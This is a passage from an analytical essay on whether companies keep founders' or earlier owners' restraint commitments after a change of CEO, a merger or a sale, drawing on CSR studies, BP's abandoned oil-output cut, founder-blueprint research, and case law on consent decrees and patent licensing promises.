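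Wernicke and colleagues put the leader's share at about half that. They used ratings by KLD, a firm that counts each company's strengths and concerns in areas such as the environment and employee relations, and subtracted the concerns from the strengths. With their preferred method, chief executives explained 29.8% of the variation in these scores between 1993 and 2015. A smaller sample from another ratings provider, Asset4, gave almost the same figure, 30.3%. But the four other methods they tried on the KLD ratings all gave a lower share.

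| Method | Sample | Leader's share | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each leader with what they inherited | 1,199 leaders, 819 companies | 29.8% | 33.8% |
| Estimate all the effects at once (multilevel model) | 1,935 leaders, 793 companies | 22.3% | 37.7% |
| Follow leaders who moved, plus others at the same companies | 159 leaders, 92 companies | 15.3% | 33.0% |
| Let the company explain all it can before adding the leader | 1,935 leaders, 793 companies | 12.7% | 46.0% |
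| Follow only leaders who moved | 48 leaders, 92 companies | 6.8% | 33.7% |

The samples differ, so the methods can't account for the whole spread. But the 22.3% and the 12.7% come from the same leaders and companies, so the choice of how to treat shared variation can change the answer by almost ten percentage points. All five methods gave the company a larger share than the leader, whereas Davidson and colleagues found the opposite. The safest reading is that leaders matter, though probably less than the company they join.

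The share of variation explained by chief executives shows how much they differ, not whether scores tend to fall when one leaves. CSR scores can also miss a broken promise, for example after a merger. A restraint commitment is perhaps closest to the concerns in KLD's ratings, because it aims to avoid harm. Chief executives explained 21.2% of the variation in concerns and 26.5% of the variation in strengths, while industry explained 13.5% of the variation in concerns and 2.4% in strengths. Compared with starting a charity programme, refusing to do something harmful may therefore depend a little less on the leader and more on what the rest of the industry does.

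Leaders also had more influence where they had more freedom. Their share was 32.7% in industries that give managers wide discretion and 27.0% in those that give them little. The gap was similar between companies with plenty of spare resources and those with few. A new chief executive likewise has more freedom to depart from a statement of principle than from a consent decree.

### Why a leader can get credit for someone else's decision

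These methods can overstate the leader's share even when applied correctly. Suppose a company's score rises by one point a year for 15 years, from 1 to 15, because its customers slowly become more demanding. Three chief executives each serve five of those years, so their average scores are 3, 8 and 13. Knowing who was in charge would explain 89% of the variation, although none of them changed anything. The year effect would remove this trend only if other companies shared it. Comparing each leader with the predecessor wouldn't help either, because the score would still be higher under each new leader.

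A more serious problem is that boards choose chief executives. A board that has already decided to drop a costly commitment may look for someone willing to do it. When the commitment ends soon after the new leader arrives, the decision looks like the leader's, but the board would have hired someone else to do the same thing. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, whose 2013 research Wernicke and colleagues build on, warned that boards often replace the chief executive when they make major changes to investment or financing.

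To reduce this problem, Wernicke and colleagues looked separately at 359 successions in which the old leader had died, fallen ill or retired normally. They counted a retirement as normal if the leader was between 63 and 71 and the company's return on assets was above the median. Chief executives still explained 26.9% of the variation, not much less than in the full sample. So boards that fire a leader to change course can't account for most of the effect.

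But this test deals only with why the old leader left, and the board still picked the successor. A board can see an ordinary retirement coming for years, so if it wants a new strategy, it can wait and then appoint someone who favours that strategy. A sudden death gives the board less time to plan, but it still makes the appointment. Some of the 26.9% may therefore be due to the board.

### What happens after a succession

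New chief executives don't usually seem to begin by cutting back on commitments. *CEO tenure and corporate social responsibility performance* (Chen, Zhou and Zhu, 2019) found that US companies between 1999 and 2013 had significantly better CSR performance early in a chief executive's tenure than later. New leaders may want to build a good reputation, and may care less about it once their position is secure. If so, a commitment could survive the handover and weaken years later, when few people would connect that with the change of chief executive.

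The circumstances of the departure probably matter too. According to *Higher Highs and Lower Lows*, a study of dismissals, chief executives who had invested more in CSR were more likely to lose their jobs when financial results were poor, but less likely when results were good. A chief executive who made a commitment is therefore most likely to be dismissed when the company is short of money, which is also when a successor has the strongest reason to cut spending. The successor might then drop the commitment despite caring about it as much as the predecessor did.

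Outside investors can speed this up. Activist investors buy shares in a company to push for changes in its strategy or management, and a leader known for social goals may attract them. Le Monde's *Emmanuel Faber's commitment to CSR may well have also attracted activist investors* (2021) made this argument about the chief executive of Danone, who had hoped to make the food company carbon neutral.

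Promoting an insider to chief executive doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its promises. At BP, an insider completed the retreat. Insiders may have more reason than outsiders to keep a promise, since they have often worked with the people who relied on it, and Shleifer and Summers thought that long service made managers feel bound to keep their word. But insiders also know what the promise costs the company, and may have been arguing against it for years.

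### BP's promise to produce less oil

Bernard Looney became BP's chief executive in February 2020. That August, BP announced in its *Form 6-K* (2020) that it expected its oil and gas production to fall by 40% by 2030, from 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2019 to about 1.5 million. (Barrels of oil equivalent measure oil and gas together.) BP also said that it would not explore in countries where it was not already producing or developing oil and gas.

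The output target was a promise to sell less of a lawful product, but it was weaker than it looked. BP wrote that it "expected" production to fall, and planned to get there partly through "active portfolio management", which includes selling oil and gas fields. A field that BP sells can keep producing for a new owner that has made no such promise, so the target limited BP's output more than the world's.

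| Announced | Aim for 2030, in million barrels a day | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | About 1.5 | Bernard Looney |
| February 2023 | About 2.0 | Bernard Looney |
| February 2025 | 2.3 to 2.5 | Murray Auchincloss |

BP first retreated under Looney, the leader who had set the target. On 7 February 2023 BP (2023) reduced the planned cut to about 25% and said it would spend up to $8 billion more on oil and gas by 2030. Looney said that the world needed energy that was "secure and affordable as well as lower carbon". Walt (2023) recalled in *BP vowed to help set the oil and gas industry on a greener path* that activists had believed in Looney when he was appointed, and that many who had supported the plan now felt betrayed.

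Looney's views may not have changed, but BP now had to forgo more profit on each barrel it left in the ground. Mathis (2023), in *BP's strategic shift reflects the new reality since Vladimir Putin's military attack*, linked the decision to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had disrupted supplies, pushed up prices and given BP record profits. BP presented the change as an addition to the plan, promising up to $8 billion of extra spending on cleaner energy and its other newer businesses. But it reduced the planned cut in output, which was the part that required it to give something up.

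If BP had set a looser 2030 target that included its Russian production, it could have said that it had nearly met the target eight years early, without giving up production anywhere else. In 2022 it stopped reporting its share of Russian production, which left its reported output about 40% below the 2019 total. But BP's actual target excluded production from Rosneft, the Russian oil company in which it owned a stake, so this drop didn't count.

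Auchincloss was BP's finance chief during the first retreat, according to Hart Energy (2023), and became chief executive in January 2024. That October, Hydrocarbon Processing's *bp abandons goal to cut oil output, resets strategy* (2024) cited three people who said that BP had already dropped its target of cutting oil output as Auchincloss tried to win back investors. BP formally announced the change on 26 February 2025. It said in *Growing shareholder value* (2025) that production would grow to between 2.3 and 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030. Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025) put 2024 production at 2.36 million, so output would stay roughly level.

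BP announced its new production goal prominently but withdrew its old promises in more general terms. In a footnote, it retired "all aims, targets and other disclosures first announced on 4 August 2020". Read literally, that includes the promise not to explore in new countries, which the announcement did not mention separately.

Looney was responsible for at least half of BP's retreat, measured in barrels. BP's 2030 production target rose by 0.5 million barrels a day under him and by another 0.3 to 0.5 million under Auchincloss. A study that simply compared BP before and after the succession would miss Looney's share, because it would use the already weakened 2023 target as its starting point.

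It is harder to tell whether Auchincloss caused the rest. Helge Lund chaired the board in 2020, when he called Looney's plan "right for bp, for our shareholders, and for wider society", and still chaired it in 2025, when he welcomed the reset. Lund said the board had worked on the new direction with Auchincloss for the previous 12 months, which was nearly all of Auchincloss's time as permanent chief executive. The board may have chosen him because it wanted to change course, or he may have persuaded it. The activist fund Elliott Management also took a stake in BP, but this put pressure on the company only from February 2025, months after reports that BP had dropped the target.

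Auchincloss stepped down in December 2025. His successor, Meg O'Neill, took over in April 2026 from the Australian energy company Woodside, according to KeyFacts Energy's *Meg O’Neill to Serve as Next CEO of bp* (2025). The trade site C-Store Dive counted her as BP's fourth chief executive since 2020. As an outsider, she had no role in either version of the target. She has promised to base decisions on value and not on "sentiment or history", according to Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026). BP planned to update its strategy in December 2026.

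O'Neill could announce a new output cut, but it would be expensive. BP has put its US biogas business up for sale, expects to write $3 billion to $4.5 billion off its newer energy businesses, and is earning more from oil and gas because of conflict in the Middle East. The cost of changing course helped CVS's tobacco ban survive two new chief executives, and a similar cost now makes BP less likely to restore the promise it abandoned.

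### Who notices when a company misses a target

A chief executive's own views matter most when nobody outside the company would punish a broken promise. Climate targets are a good way to test whether anyone would, because many companies set them for the same year and the results are fairly easy to check. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with targets for cutting their emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets and 88 failed. The other 320 had not disclosed the outcome by 2021, so their targets had in effect disappeared.

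Some of the companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones. The Finnish airline Finnair promised in 2017 to lower its carbon intensity by about 17% by 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the airline's 2020 financial statements didn't mention that target and gave new ones for 2025 and 2045 instead. But Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result for companies that had promised an absolute cut, and 63.2% of those whose targets disappeared would have missed them. The pandemic wasn't the main reason targets disappeared, because only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

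The public hardly reacted. Jiang and colleagues found media coverage of only three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. Missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price, the tone of its environmental coverage, its environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from its shareholders. The researchers tested whether people had forgiven the companies because their targets were ambitious or because of the pandemic, but neither explained the result. Announcing a target had improved media coverage and ratings, so a company could benefit from making a promise and face almost no penalty for breaking it.

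The media reported only three of the failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, all of which had admitted failure in their own reports. Around the time of the articles, FedEx's shares did about 4% worse than expected and Kraft Heinz's about 6% worse. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are too few to show that the articles caused either result, but the pattern suggests that media attention can hurt a company that breaks a promise. That risk also gives a new chief executive a reason to let an inherited target disappear instead of admitting that the company will miss it.

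In the energy industry, only two companies in the sample had openly failed to meet their targets, while about 39% had let their targets disappear. BP was more open and announced both of its retreats. Journalists covered them widely, partly because BP is famous and had promoted its original promise so heavily.

These results probably apply better to some promises than to others. Customers can see whether CVS sells cigarettes, but they can't see a factory's emissions or what an army does with software. When outsiders can't see a promise being broken, its survival depends much more on the people inside the company. Many more climate promises will soon face this test. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of those targets are at risk.

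## Can founders' commitments persist in an organization's habits, identity and memory?

A company can keep its founder's practices long after the founder has left. Researchers have shown this mainly for how companies hire and manage people, and much less for what they refuse to sell. In a study of young Silicon Valley firms, those that changed the founder's model of employment lost more long-serving staff and failed more often. Hiring an outsider as chief executive made no clear difference to failure rates. A founder's ban on a product is probably safest when employees took their jobs partly because of it, or when it is part of a routine that works even if nobody remembers the reason.

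### What should happen when the founder leaves

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organizations take on the features that are normal when they are founded and then keep them, partly out of tradition and partly because people inside have a stake in them. Construction, for example, kept its old craft organization for these reasons and because crafts suited the work. Researchers call this process imprinting. Under the stricter definition that Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave in 2013, an organization goes through a short period when it is unusually open to influence, takes on features of its surroundings during that period, and keeps them even after the surroundings change considerably. If a founder's ban is an imprint, it should survive a successor who doesn't care about it, because the company's products, suppliers and habits have developed around it.

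Stuart Albert and David Whetten's 1985 work on organizational identity suggests a different reason. They treated identity as claims about what is central to an organization, what distinguishes it from others and what connects it to its past, according to Talking About Organizations' *Stuart Albert*. Whetten later added that a feature need not be old to be part of an organization's identity, since an organization can signal that it means a recent commitment to last. A successor who drops a ban should meet resistance and resignations, but only while employees see the ban as part of what their company is.

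James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson (1991) defined organizational memory as stored information about past decisions that can affect later ones. A company holds this information in several places, including its employees' heads and its procedures, but it affects decisions only when someone retrieves it. After a founder leaves, employees could therefore break one of the founder's bans by accident, without any argument, because nobody would know they were breaking it.

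### The models that founders started with

Researchers at Stanford studied young technology companies to test how long founders' ideas last. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) first reported on 100 companies, and *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) used a larger sample of 173. All 173 had at least ten employees, and nearly all were no more than ten years old when the researchers first visited. The researchers asked a founder of each company whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive the same about the present.

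The answers differed in what was supposed to keep employees at the company, how the company chose them and how it controlled their work. These three dimensions allow 36 combinations, but most companies matched or came close to one of five.

| Founder's model | Why people stay | Whom the company hires | Who or what controls the work | Companies founded on it | Share that still had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
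| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the right skills | Colleagues | 50 | 52% |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | People who fit in | Colleagues | 21 | 71% |
| Star | Interesting work | People with the most potential | Professional standards | 15 | 53% |
| Autocracy | Money | People with the right skills | The boss | 10 | 40% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the right skills | Formal rules | 9 | 67% |
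| None of these | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 48 | 54% still had none |

The table counts a company as keeping its founding model if it stayed close to that model. By a stricter measure, only 44% of the companies with usable data on staff turnover had the same answers on all three dimensions as at their founding. The figure was 57% where a founder was still chief executive and 23% where someone else had taken over. So a founder's departure made change much more likely, but more than four in ten founders who stayed had revised their own model.

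Some of this stability may come from the coding. When an answer was unclear, the researchers chose the options that make up the engineering model. A company whose founder and chief executive both gave vague answers would therefore look like an engineering company that had never changed.

### What a change did to the staff

Baron and colleagues then compared these changes with annual staff turnover between 1991 and 1995. They used the square root of the turnover rate, which reduces the influence of a few companies with very high rates. Their simplest estimate was:

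square root of turnover (%) = 2.594 + 0.660 × number of dimensions changed

A company that kept its founder's model would have a predicted turnover of about 7% a year (2.594 squared). A company that changed all three dimensions of the model would have about 21%. (*Labor Pains* gives the difference as 3.92 points, but that figure squares the effect of the change without first adding 2.594.) If both rates held for four years, the first company would keep about 76% of its original staff and the second about 39%. The effect of a change remained strong after the researchers adjusted for company size, age, industry and finances.

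A new chief executive affected employee turnover mostly through changes to the company's model. Turnover was higher in years when the chief executive changed, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for changes to the model. Founders who abandoned their own model and stayed in charge seemed to face slightly more turnover than newcomers who abandoned the founder's model. Baron and colleagues suggest that such a founder constantly reminds employees how far the company has strayed from its original model.

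The people who left seem to have been mostly long-serving employees. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with five or more years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share who had joined in the past six months was about 5.1 points higher, even after adjusting for recent turnover. Long-serving employees are the most likely to remember a promise and why the founder made it, so if they leave over one broken promise, management will find the next one easier to break.

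The timing is a weakness of this analysis. Baron and colleagues couldn't date the changes, so some companies may have changed their model because staff were already leaving. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, avoided part of this problem by following the companies until June 2001 and counting only failures that came after the interviews. They sorted 156 companies by what had happened to them:

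| | Kept the founder's model | Changed the founder's model |
|---|---|---|
| Had not hired an outsider as chief executive | 63 | 33 |
| Had hired an outsider as chief executive | 18 | 42 |

Changing the original model roughly tripled the risk of failure at any given time, while hiring an outsider had no appreciable effect by itself. Both slowed the growth of market value at companies that went public. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) wrote in a summary that what mattered was whether the original model "was preserved in the transition". But the estimate of failure risk is based on only 28 failures, and a company in trouble may change its model in desperation and then fail anyway.

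### Survivors and hindsight

The Stanford sample probably makes founders' models look more durable than they are, because it includes only companies that survived long enough for the researchers to find them. Suppose that 100 companies start out and half of them soon change their founder's model. If 10% of the companies that kept the model and 30% of those that changed it fail early, 45 that kept it and 35 that changed it will survive. Among the survivors, 56% will have kept their founder's model, compared with 50% of the original companies. The bias would be larger if early changes were more dangerous than later ones.

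Hindsight is a problem for the idea of imprinting. It is easy to trace a lasting feature of an old company to its founder, even though the feature may have lasted because it was profitable, a possibility Stinchcombe acknowledged for the building crafts. Founders who describe the early days years later may also unconsciously fit the story to what the company became.

The Stanford researchers had a partial answer to the second problem. In earlier work, they found that the founder's model was strongly related to how many managers and administrators a company employed when they visited, but the current chief executive's was not. If people had been adjusting their stories to fit the present, the current chief executive's answers should have matched the staffing better. Some founders also admitted that their original ideas had been naive. The staffing finding is good evidence against invented memories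 but weaker evidence of a lasting imprint, because a recent chief executive may not have had time to change the staffing.

To test whether habit sustains a product ban, researchers would have to record the ban when the company adopts it, then check whether it survives once it has become expensive and the founder has left. Monsanto's pledge never became expensive, and by the time CVS's chief executive retired, the company had commercial reasons not to resume selling tobacco, so neither case provides much evidence about habit.

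### Whether a product ban is part of the core

Refusing to sell something may shape a company less deeply than the way it treats employees. Hannan and colleagues write that companies regularly change their products, leaders and legal owners without losing their identity, but can't easily change the terms on which people work without affecting it. In an example they take from 1984 research, universities change their textbooks all the time, but one that tried to replace the liberal arts with vocational training would face enormous resistance, because the curriculum determines who works there and who gets the money.

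Whether a ban is central to a company or easily replaced depends largely on whether people joined because of it. Google DeepMind's military restrictions seem to have been central for some of its staff, who petitioned and in a few cases resigned. Smith & Wesson's dealer code was more peripheral, and there is no sign that its factory workers had joined the company to see guns sold more carefully. The Stanford results would lead us to expect a disruptive reversal at Google and an easy one at Smith & Wesson. Google's reversal did provoke more protest inside the company, but too few people left to stop it. The Stanford companies were far smaller, so each of their engineers was harder to lose.

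Competition for staff also mattered. Engineers were so scarce in Silicon Valley in the 1990s that those who disliked a change could easily find another job. Employees with few other offers may object just as strongly but stay.

### How a mission drifts

Organizations can also lose a founding purpose gradually, which researchers call mission drift. Google's military work grew this way before the company deleted its pledges. Managers may never decide to abandon the mission, but the organization's identity changes as they hire different people or accept money on new terms. In 2002, Tammar Zilber described a rape crisis centre, once led by feminist activists, whose identity changed after it hired professional social workers.

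The social workers had presumably come to help the same women, which makes this kind of drift hard to oppose. Each appointment can be sensible on its own. Larkfield, the hypothetical drone maker that promised never to build armed drones, might similarly hire a sales team from the defence industry because they know how to win government contracts. The team could sell unarmed surveillance drones for years without breaking the promise. By the time an army asked for a weapon mount, many of the people deciding how to respond might see the ban as an odd rule from before their time.

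Investors can also push a company towards bureaucracy. In the Stanford study, companies whose chief executives favoured a bureaucratic model were more likely to have venture capital and had usually had it for longer. Venture capitalists often help young companies hire managers, and may insist on new ones if a company is doing badly. But they may also prefer companies that are already becoming more formal, so the link doesn't prove that investors caused the change.

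Revising a founder's model is sometimes a good idea. A move from a bureaucratic model to an engineering one seemed to be followed by fewer staff departures, though the evidence comes from a single company. Doctors reacted badly when American healthcare organizations began paying them by the number of patients they saw. Some turned to unions because the scheme conflicted with how they understood their job. In each example, people's opinion of the new arrangement and the disruption of leaving the old one both mattered. A successor who replaces a founder's ban with a rule that staff find more sensible may therefore meet little resistance, even if outsiders see the change as a retreat.

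Some founders have not trusted culture to prevent drift. When Ben & Jerry's founders sold the ice-cream company, for instance, the deal included formal protections for its social mission.

### How a French engine maker forgot its foreign help

A company can also keep its identity while doing things that contradict it. In *Collective Memory Meets Organizational Identity*, Anteby and Molnár (2012) studied nearly 50 years of the history of Snecma, France's largest aircraft engine maker. General de Gaulle's government founded Snecma in 1945, largely out of a company it had nationalized for working too closely with the German occupiers. Snecma was supposed to restore France's technical independence. Employees came to see it as a national project, and one retiree told the researchers that "Snecma's success was France's success."

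But France didn't have the expertise to build the engines its air force wanted. The government hired 120 German and Austrian engineers and technicians under Herman Oestrich, who had led BMW's work on jet engines during the war. By 1948 their designs had given Snecma its first successful military jet engine, the ATAR. From 1969 it worked with General Electric (GE) of the United States on civilian engines, including the CFM56, which made Snecma a leading supplier to airlines.

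Anteby and Molnár read all 309 surviving issues of Snecma's staff bulletin from 1953 to 1999 and measured how many pages each subject received. They also drew on interviews with 70 retirees and on 71 other publications. The bulletins often described the engines without mentioning the Germans or Americans who had helped build them, a practice Anteby and Molnár call "structural omission". Elsewhere the editors mentioned foreign help but offset it with reminders of Snecma's French identity, which the researchers call "preemptive neutralization".

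More than a dozen editors produced the bulletin over the years, and top management approved its contents. The forgetting therefore outlasted the people who began it, as a founder's rule might. But in 1973 the company's elected labour council warned that Snecma must not become "a subcontractor to GE", so employees could still find a less flattering version of events.

Anteby and Molnár conclude that repeated forgetting helped to sustain Snecma's identity. They show convincingly that the bulletins were selective, but it is harder to know how much difference this made. Snecma was a state-owned defence supplier in a country that took great pride in its technology, and its employees might have felt the same way if the bulletins had been candid. Anteby and Molnár had no similar company with more candid bulletins to compare it with.

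For restraint commitments, the case is a reason to be wary of a strong identity. Larkfield's staff might be proud to work for a peaceful drone company, and its managers could protect that pride by leaving military orders out of the newsletter. A leader can also keep the old label and change what it covers. After Google deleted its list of excluded applications, for example, Demis Hassabis said that nothing had changed about the company's principles. Gioia, Schultz and Corley argue in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability* (2000) that identity is fairly fluid to begin with, and that this helps organizations change. If they are right, employees may feel that their company is the same as ever while it drops the promise that attracted them.

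Specific wording makes a commitment harder to reinterpret. A company that says "We build drones for good" can argue that this covers selling an armed drone to a democracy, but a company that says "we do not build armed drones" can't. An identity based on the second statement gives employees a definite standard to check the company's orders against.

### Where Larkfield keeps its ban

Suppose Larkfield's founder refused a large military order in the company's second year and then banned armed drones. Walsh and Ungson listed five places where an organization can store such a decision internally, and added external archives. *Technology Is Not Enough*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research that started from the same five places and also looked at electronic records, which at Larkfield would include old emails about the order.

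| Store | What it holds at Larkfield | After a mass departure | After a reorganization | After a merger with Brandt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Engineers who remember the refused order | Lost | Survives | Fades as they leave |
| Culture | The story that new staff hear about it | Mostly lost | Weaker | Brandt's stories crowd it out |
| Procedures | Order software that rejects weapon mounts | Survives for a while | At risk | Brandt's software probably replaces it |
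| Roles | A reviewer who can veto a sale | Survives if someone fills the post | Most at risk | At risk as a duplicate post |
| Workplace | A factory with nowhere to store explosives | Survives | Survives unless the factory moves | Matters little if Brandt has other factories |
| Outside archives | Press reports and saved web pages | Survive | Survive | Survive |

If most of the engineers left in one month, the software would go on rejecting weapon mounts, but nobody could explain why. A new sales manager might report the rejection as a fault and a technician might fix it, ending the ban without either of them choosing to. *Embodying Organizational Memory* makes the related argument that records strongly affect an organization only if a community of people also carries the memory. Slow turnover is less dangerous than a mass departure, even if just as many people eventually leave, because each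 newcomer can still learn the ban's history from someone who was there.

A reorganization can remove the means of enforcing a founder's commitment even when employees remember it. Suppose a founder banned certain sales and gave a reviewer the power to veto them. The reviewer's post may disappear when managers merge two departments, and the veto goes with it. Engineers who remember the ban can still object to a sale, but they can't stop it. Managers can move the veto to another job, but only if they know it exists, and an organization chart shows the post without the reason for it.

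The merger is the hardest test because it affects nearly every internal store at once. Brandt has its own software, reviewers and factories, and no reason to keep two of each. It may also lose Larkfield's people. Kim (2018) used US census data on acquisitions of technology start-ups and found that workers who arrived through an acquisition left at higher rates than the buyer's regular hires. Kim argues that this is because most of them never chose to join the new company. At Larkfield, the engineers who cared most about the ban would have the strongest reason to leave.

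Keeping copies of a ban in several places helps only if they don't all fail together. If each of three copies had an independent 50% chance of surviving, at least one would survive 87.5% of the time. But if one decision by Brandt can erase all three, the chance is no better than 50%, however many copies Larkfield made. The most useful extra copy is therefore one that the buyer doesn't control.

Campaigners had a copy of Monsanto's 1999 letter, which helped them get the original wording restored in 2006. But people who hold a copy first have to notice the change, and they may never see a staff bulletin or a private sales contract.

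## Can courts and regulators hold a buyer to the seller's promise?

Regulators can sometimes hold a buyer to a seller's promise, mostly when customers or competitors relied on it and would be hurt if it ended. In 2008 the FTC stopped a company from going back on a licensing promise made in 1994 by an earlier owner of its patents. Pledges like Monsanto's and Google's are much harder to enforce, because most of the people who cared about them had not bought anything because of them. When the US Department of Justice reviewed Bayer's purchase of Monsanto, it obtained a long and strict court order, but none of the order's sixteen sections deals with sterile seed.

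### How an order reaches a later owner

A court order binds the company it names. Suppose a court had ordered Larkfield, the hypothetical drone maker, never to arm its drones, and the defence company Brandt then bought Larkfield's shares. Larkfield would still have to obey. Brandt would generally be in contempt only if it knew about the order and helped Larkfield break it. If Brandt bought the factory and designs instead of the shares, it would be less certain whether Brandt had to obey the order.

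Lawyers try to remove the uncertainty by defining the company to include its "successors and assigns". The Department of Justice's proposed judgment in *United States of America v. Bayer AG and Monsanto Company* (2018) does this for every company it binds. But in *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the Supreme Court explained that these words don't automatically bind every later owner, because a court must still look at how the buyer is connected to the original company. In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), the Court allowed labour regulators to enforce an order against a buyer that knew of the seller's violation when it bought the business. A careful buyer reads such orders before it pays, so Brandt would probably have trouble claiming ignorance.

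A regulator can avoid the question by making the buyer a party to the case. When the German chemical company BASF was buying the businesses that Bayer had to sell, the Justice Department had BASF joined as a defendant, which let the department ask the court to punish it directly. In its 2008 patent case, the FTC instead barred the owner from transferring the patents to anyone who had not first agreed to obey the order.

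Orders are easier to enforce if the regulator hears about a sale in advance. FTC orders commonly require a company to give about 30 days' notice of a merger or sale that could affect its compliance. The 30-day notice rule in the Bayer judgment covers purchases instead. Bayer must tell the department before it buys into certain seed or digital-farming businesses, even if ordinary merger law would not require a report.

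The judgment also provides for a monitoring trustee, whom Bayer pays but who reports to the department. The trustee can inspect the companies' records and interview their staff. Every six months the trustee audits the rules that keep confidential information away from employees who sell competing products. When someone new takes over a job covered by those rules, the company must give them a copy of the judgment and brief them on it every year. The new employee must certify that they understand the judgment and know that a breach could lead to contempt of court. A rule like this would have made Larkfield's ban much harder to forget after its engineers left.

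But these orders expire. The Bayer judgment lasts ten years, and the department can end it after six if it decides the order is no longer needed. The FTC's patent order lasts 20 years. Monsanto's pledge had no end date, but a regulator that turned it into an order would probably have protected it for only a limited time.

### When the new owner wants different terms

The modern test for changing a consent decree comes from a dispute over a Boston jail. Prisoners awaiting trial had sued over conditions in the jail, which was built in 1848. In 1979 the officials who ran it agreed to a decree promising a new jail with 309 single cells. They expected the number of male prisoners to fall from 245 to 226. It rose instead, and the court approved a larger building. In 1989, with construction still under way, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells.

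The trial judge refused, relying on a 1932 case about a promise much closer to corporate restraint. In 1920 the big meatpacking companies had settled an antitrust suit by accepting a decree that kept them out of other food businesses. When the companies later asked to loosen the decree, the Supreme Court refused and wrote that they needed to show a "grievous wrong".

In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court decided that this standard was too strict for decrees that reform public institutions. A party that wants to change such a decree must show a significant change in the facts or the law, and the new terms must suit that change. A court might change the decree if compliance had become much more burdensome, if unforeseen obstacles had made the decree unworkable, or if enforcing it would harm the public. But it should not do so merely because "it is no longer convenient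 to live with" the terms. A party that expected the problem when it signed has a heavy burden to convince the court that it agreed in good faith, made a reasonable effort to comply and should still be released.

By this reasoning, a change of owner should not be enough to justify relief from the order. If Brandt bought Larkfield knowing about the order, it would be asking for relief from a burden it had chosen. It would have a better argument if a war had broken out and the government urgently needed armed drones, because that would be a change in the outside world.

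It is less clear whether private companies can use the *Rufo* test at all. *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb, 1997) reported that lower courts were divided over how far the test applied beyond public institutions. In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), the Supreme Court said flexibility was particularly important when a decree ran for many years and dictated how a state or city spent its budget. A drone maker can't make that argument about public budgets, so a court might hold it to a stricter standard.

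The Justice Department tried to prevent this kind of request in the Bayer case. Bayer, Monsanto and BASF all declared they would not later claim hardship as a reason to change the judgment. But the court kept its power to modify any term. These protections also help only if someone opposes the change. In 2002, Smith & Wesson didn't need to prove that circumstances had changed, because Boston itself asked the court to vacate the decree.

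### Why restrictions follow land but not ordinary goods

Most private promises that bind later owners without a court order concern land. In *Tulk v. Moxhay* (1848), an English court stopped the new owner of the garden in London's Leicester Square from building on it. An earlier buyer had promised to keep it as an open garden, and the new owner knew about the promise when he bought it. American courts also enforce many such restrictions. Land stays in one place, a buyer can usually find the restriction in public records, and often a neighbour benefits from it and can sue.

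Goods are different because they change hands often and nobody keeps a register of promises about them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the printer company Lexmark had sold cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and not resell them. Impression Products bought, refilled and resold the empty cartridges. The Supreme Court ruled that Lexmark could not use its patents to stop this, although it might still sue the original customers for breaking their contracts. The justices worried that a ruling for Lexmark would disrupt ordinary trade, because a garage that repairs and resells used cars could not operate if it had to check whether the maker of every part had restricted its resale.

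This limits Larkfield's control over its own products. It could make each customer promise not to arm a drone, but someone who bought the drone second-hand would generally be free to arm it. A deed could ban weapons work at Larkfield's factory, but Brandt could move production elsewhere unless it had also accepted a covenant in the sale contract.

Patents fall somewhere between land and goods. The buyer of a patent generally has to respect any licence that the previous owner granted. But if the previous owner only promised to license the patent to anyone who asked, and nobody has asked, there is no licence for the buyer to respect. The FTC faced this problem in its case against Negotiated Data Solutions (N-Data).

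### A promise that passed through three owners

In 1994 the IEEE, an engineering association, was writing a standard for Fast Ethernet, a quicker way to connect computers in an office. It wanted the new equipment to work with the old. National Semiconductor, a chip maker, offered NWay, a technology that let devices detect each other's capabilities. Other companies had rival designs, and the IEEE's committee also considered leaving the feature out.

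National told the committee that it had applied for a patent. In a letter dated 7 June 1994, it promised that anyone who asked could license NWay for a single payment of $1,000. The committee chose NWay, and Fast Ethernet became the dominant standard. After that, manufacturers could not switch to another design without making their products incompatible with millions of existing devices.

In 1998, National transferred the patents to Vertical Networks, a start-up founded by former National employees. It gave Vertical a copy of the letter, and the transfer agreement warned that the patents might be "encumbered" by promises to standards bodies. But when Vertical needed money a few years later, it wrote to the IEEE that new terms would "supersede" the old ones. It offered licences at its "then current royalty rates" and sued several companies that used the technology.

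In late 2003 Vertical passed the patents to N-Data, a company owned by Alan Loudermilk, who had been Vertical's outside patent lawyer. Loudermilk had acknowledged in writing that National had warned him about the encumbrance. N-Data still refused to grant licences for $1,000 and threatened to sue companies that would not pay far more. This is the FTC's account in the Federal Register (2008), though N-Data settled without admitting that it had broken the law.

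The case is an imperfect match for a restraint commitment, because National had limited the price of its technology, not how it could be used. But like a successor who inherits a pledge, N-Data had made no promise itself, knew about the old one, and could make more money by ignoring it.

### Why the FTC called it unfair

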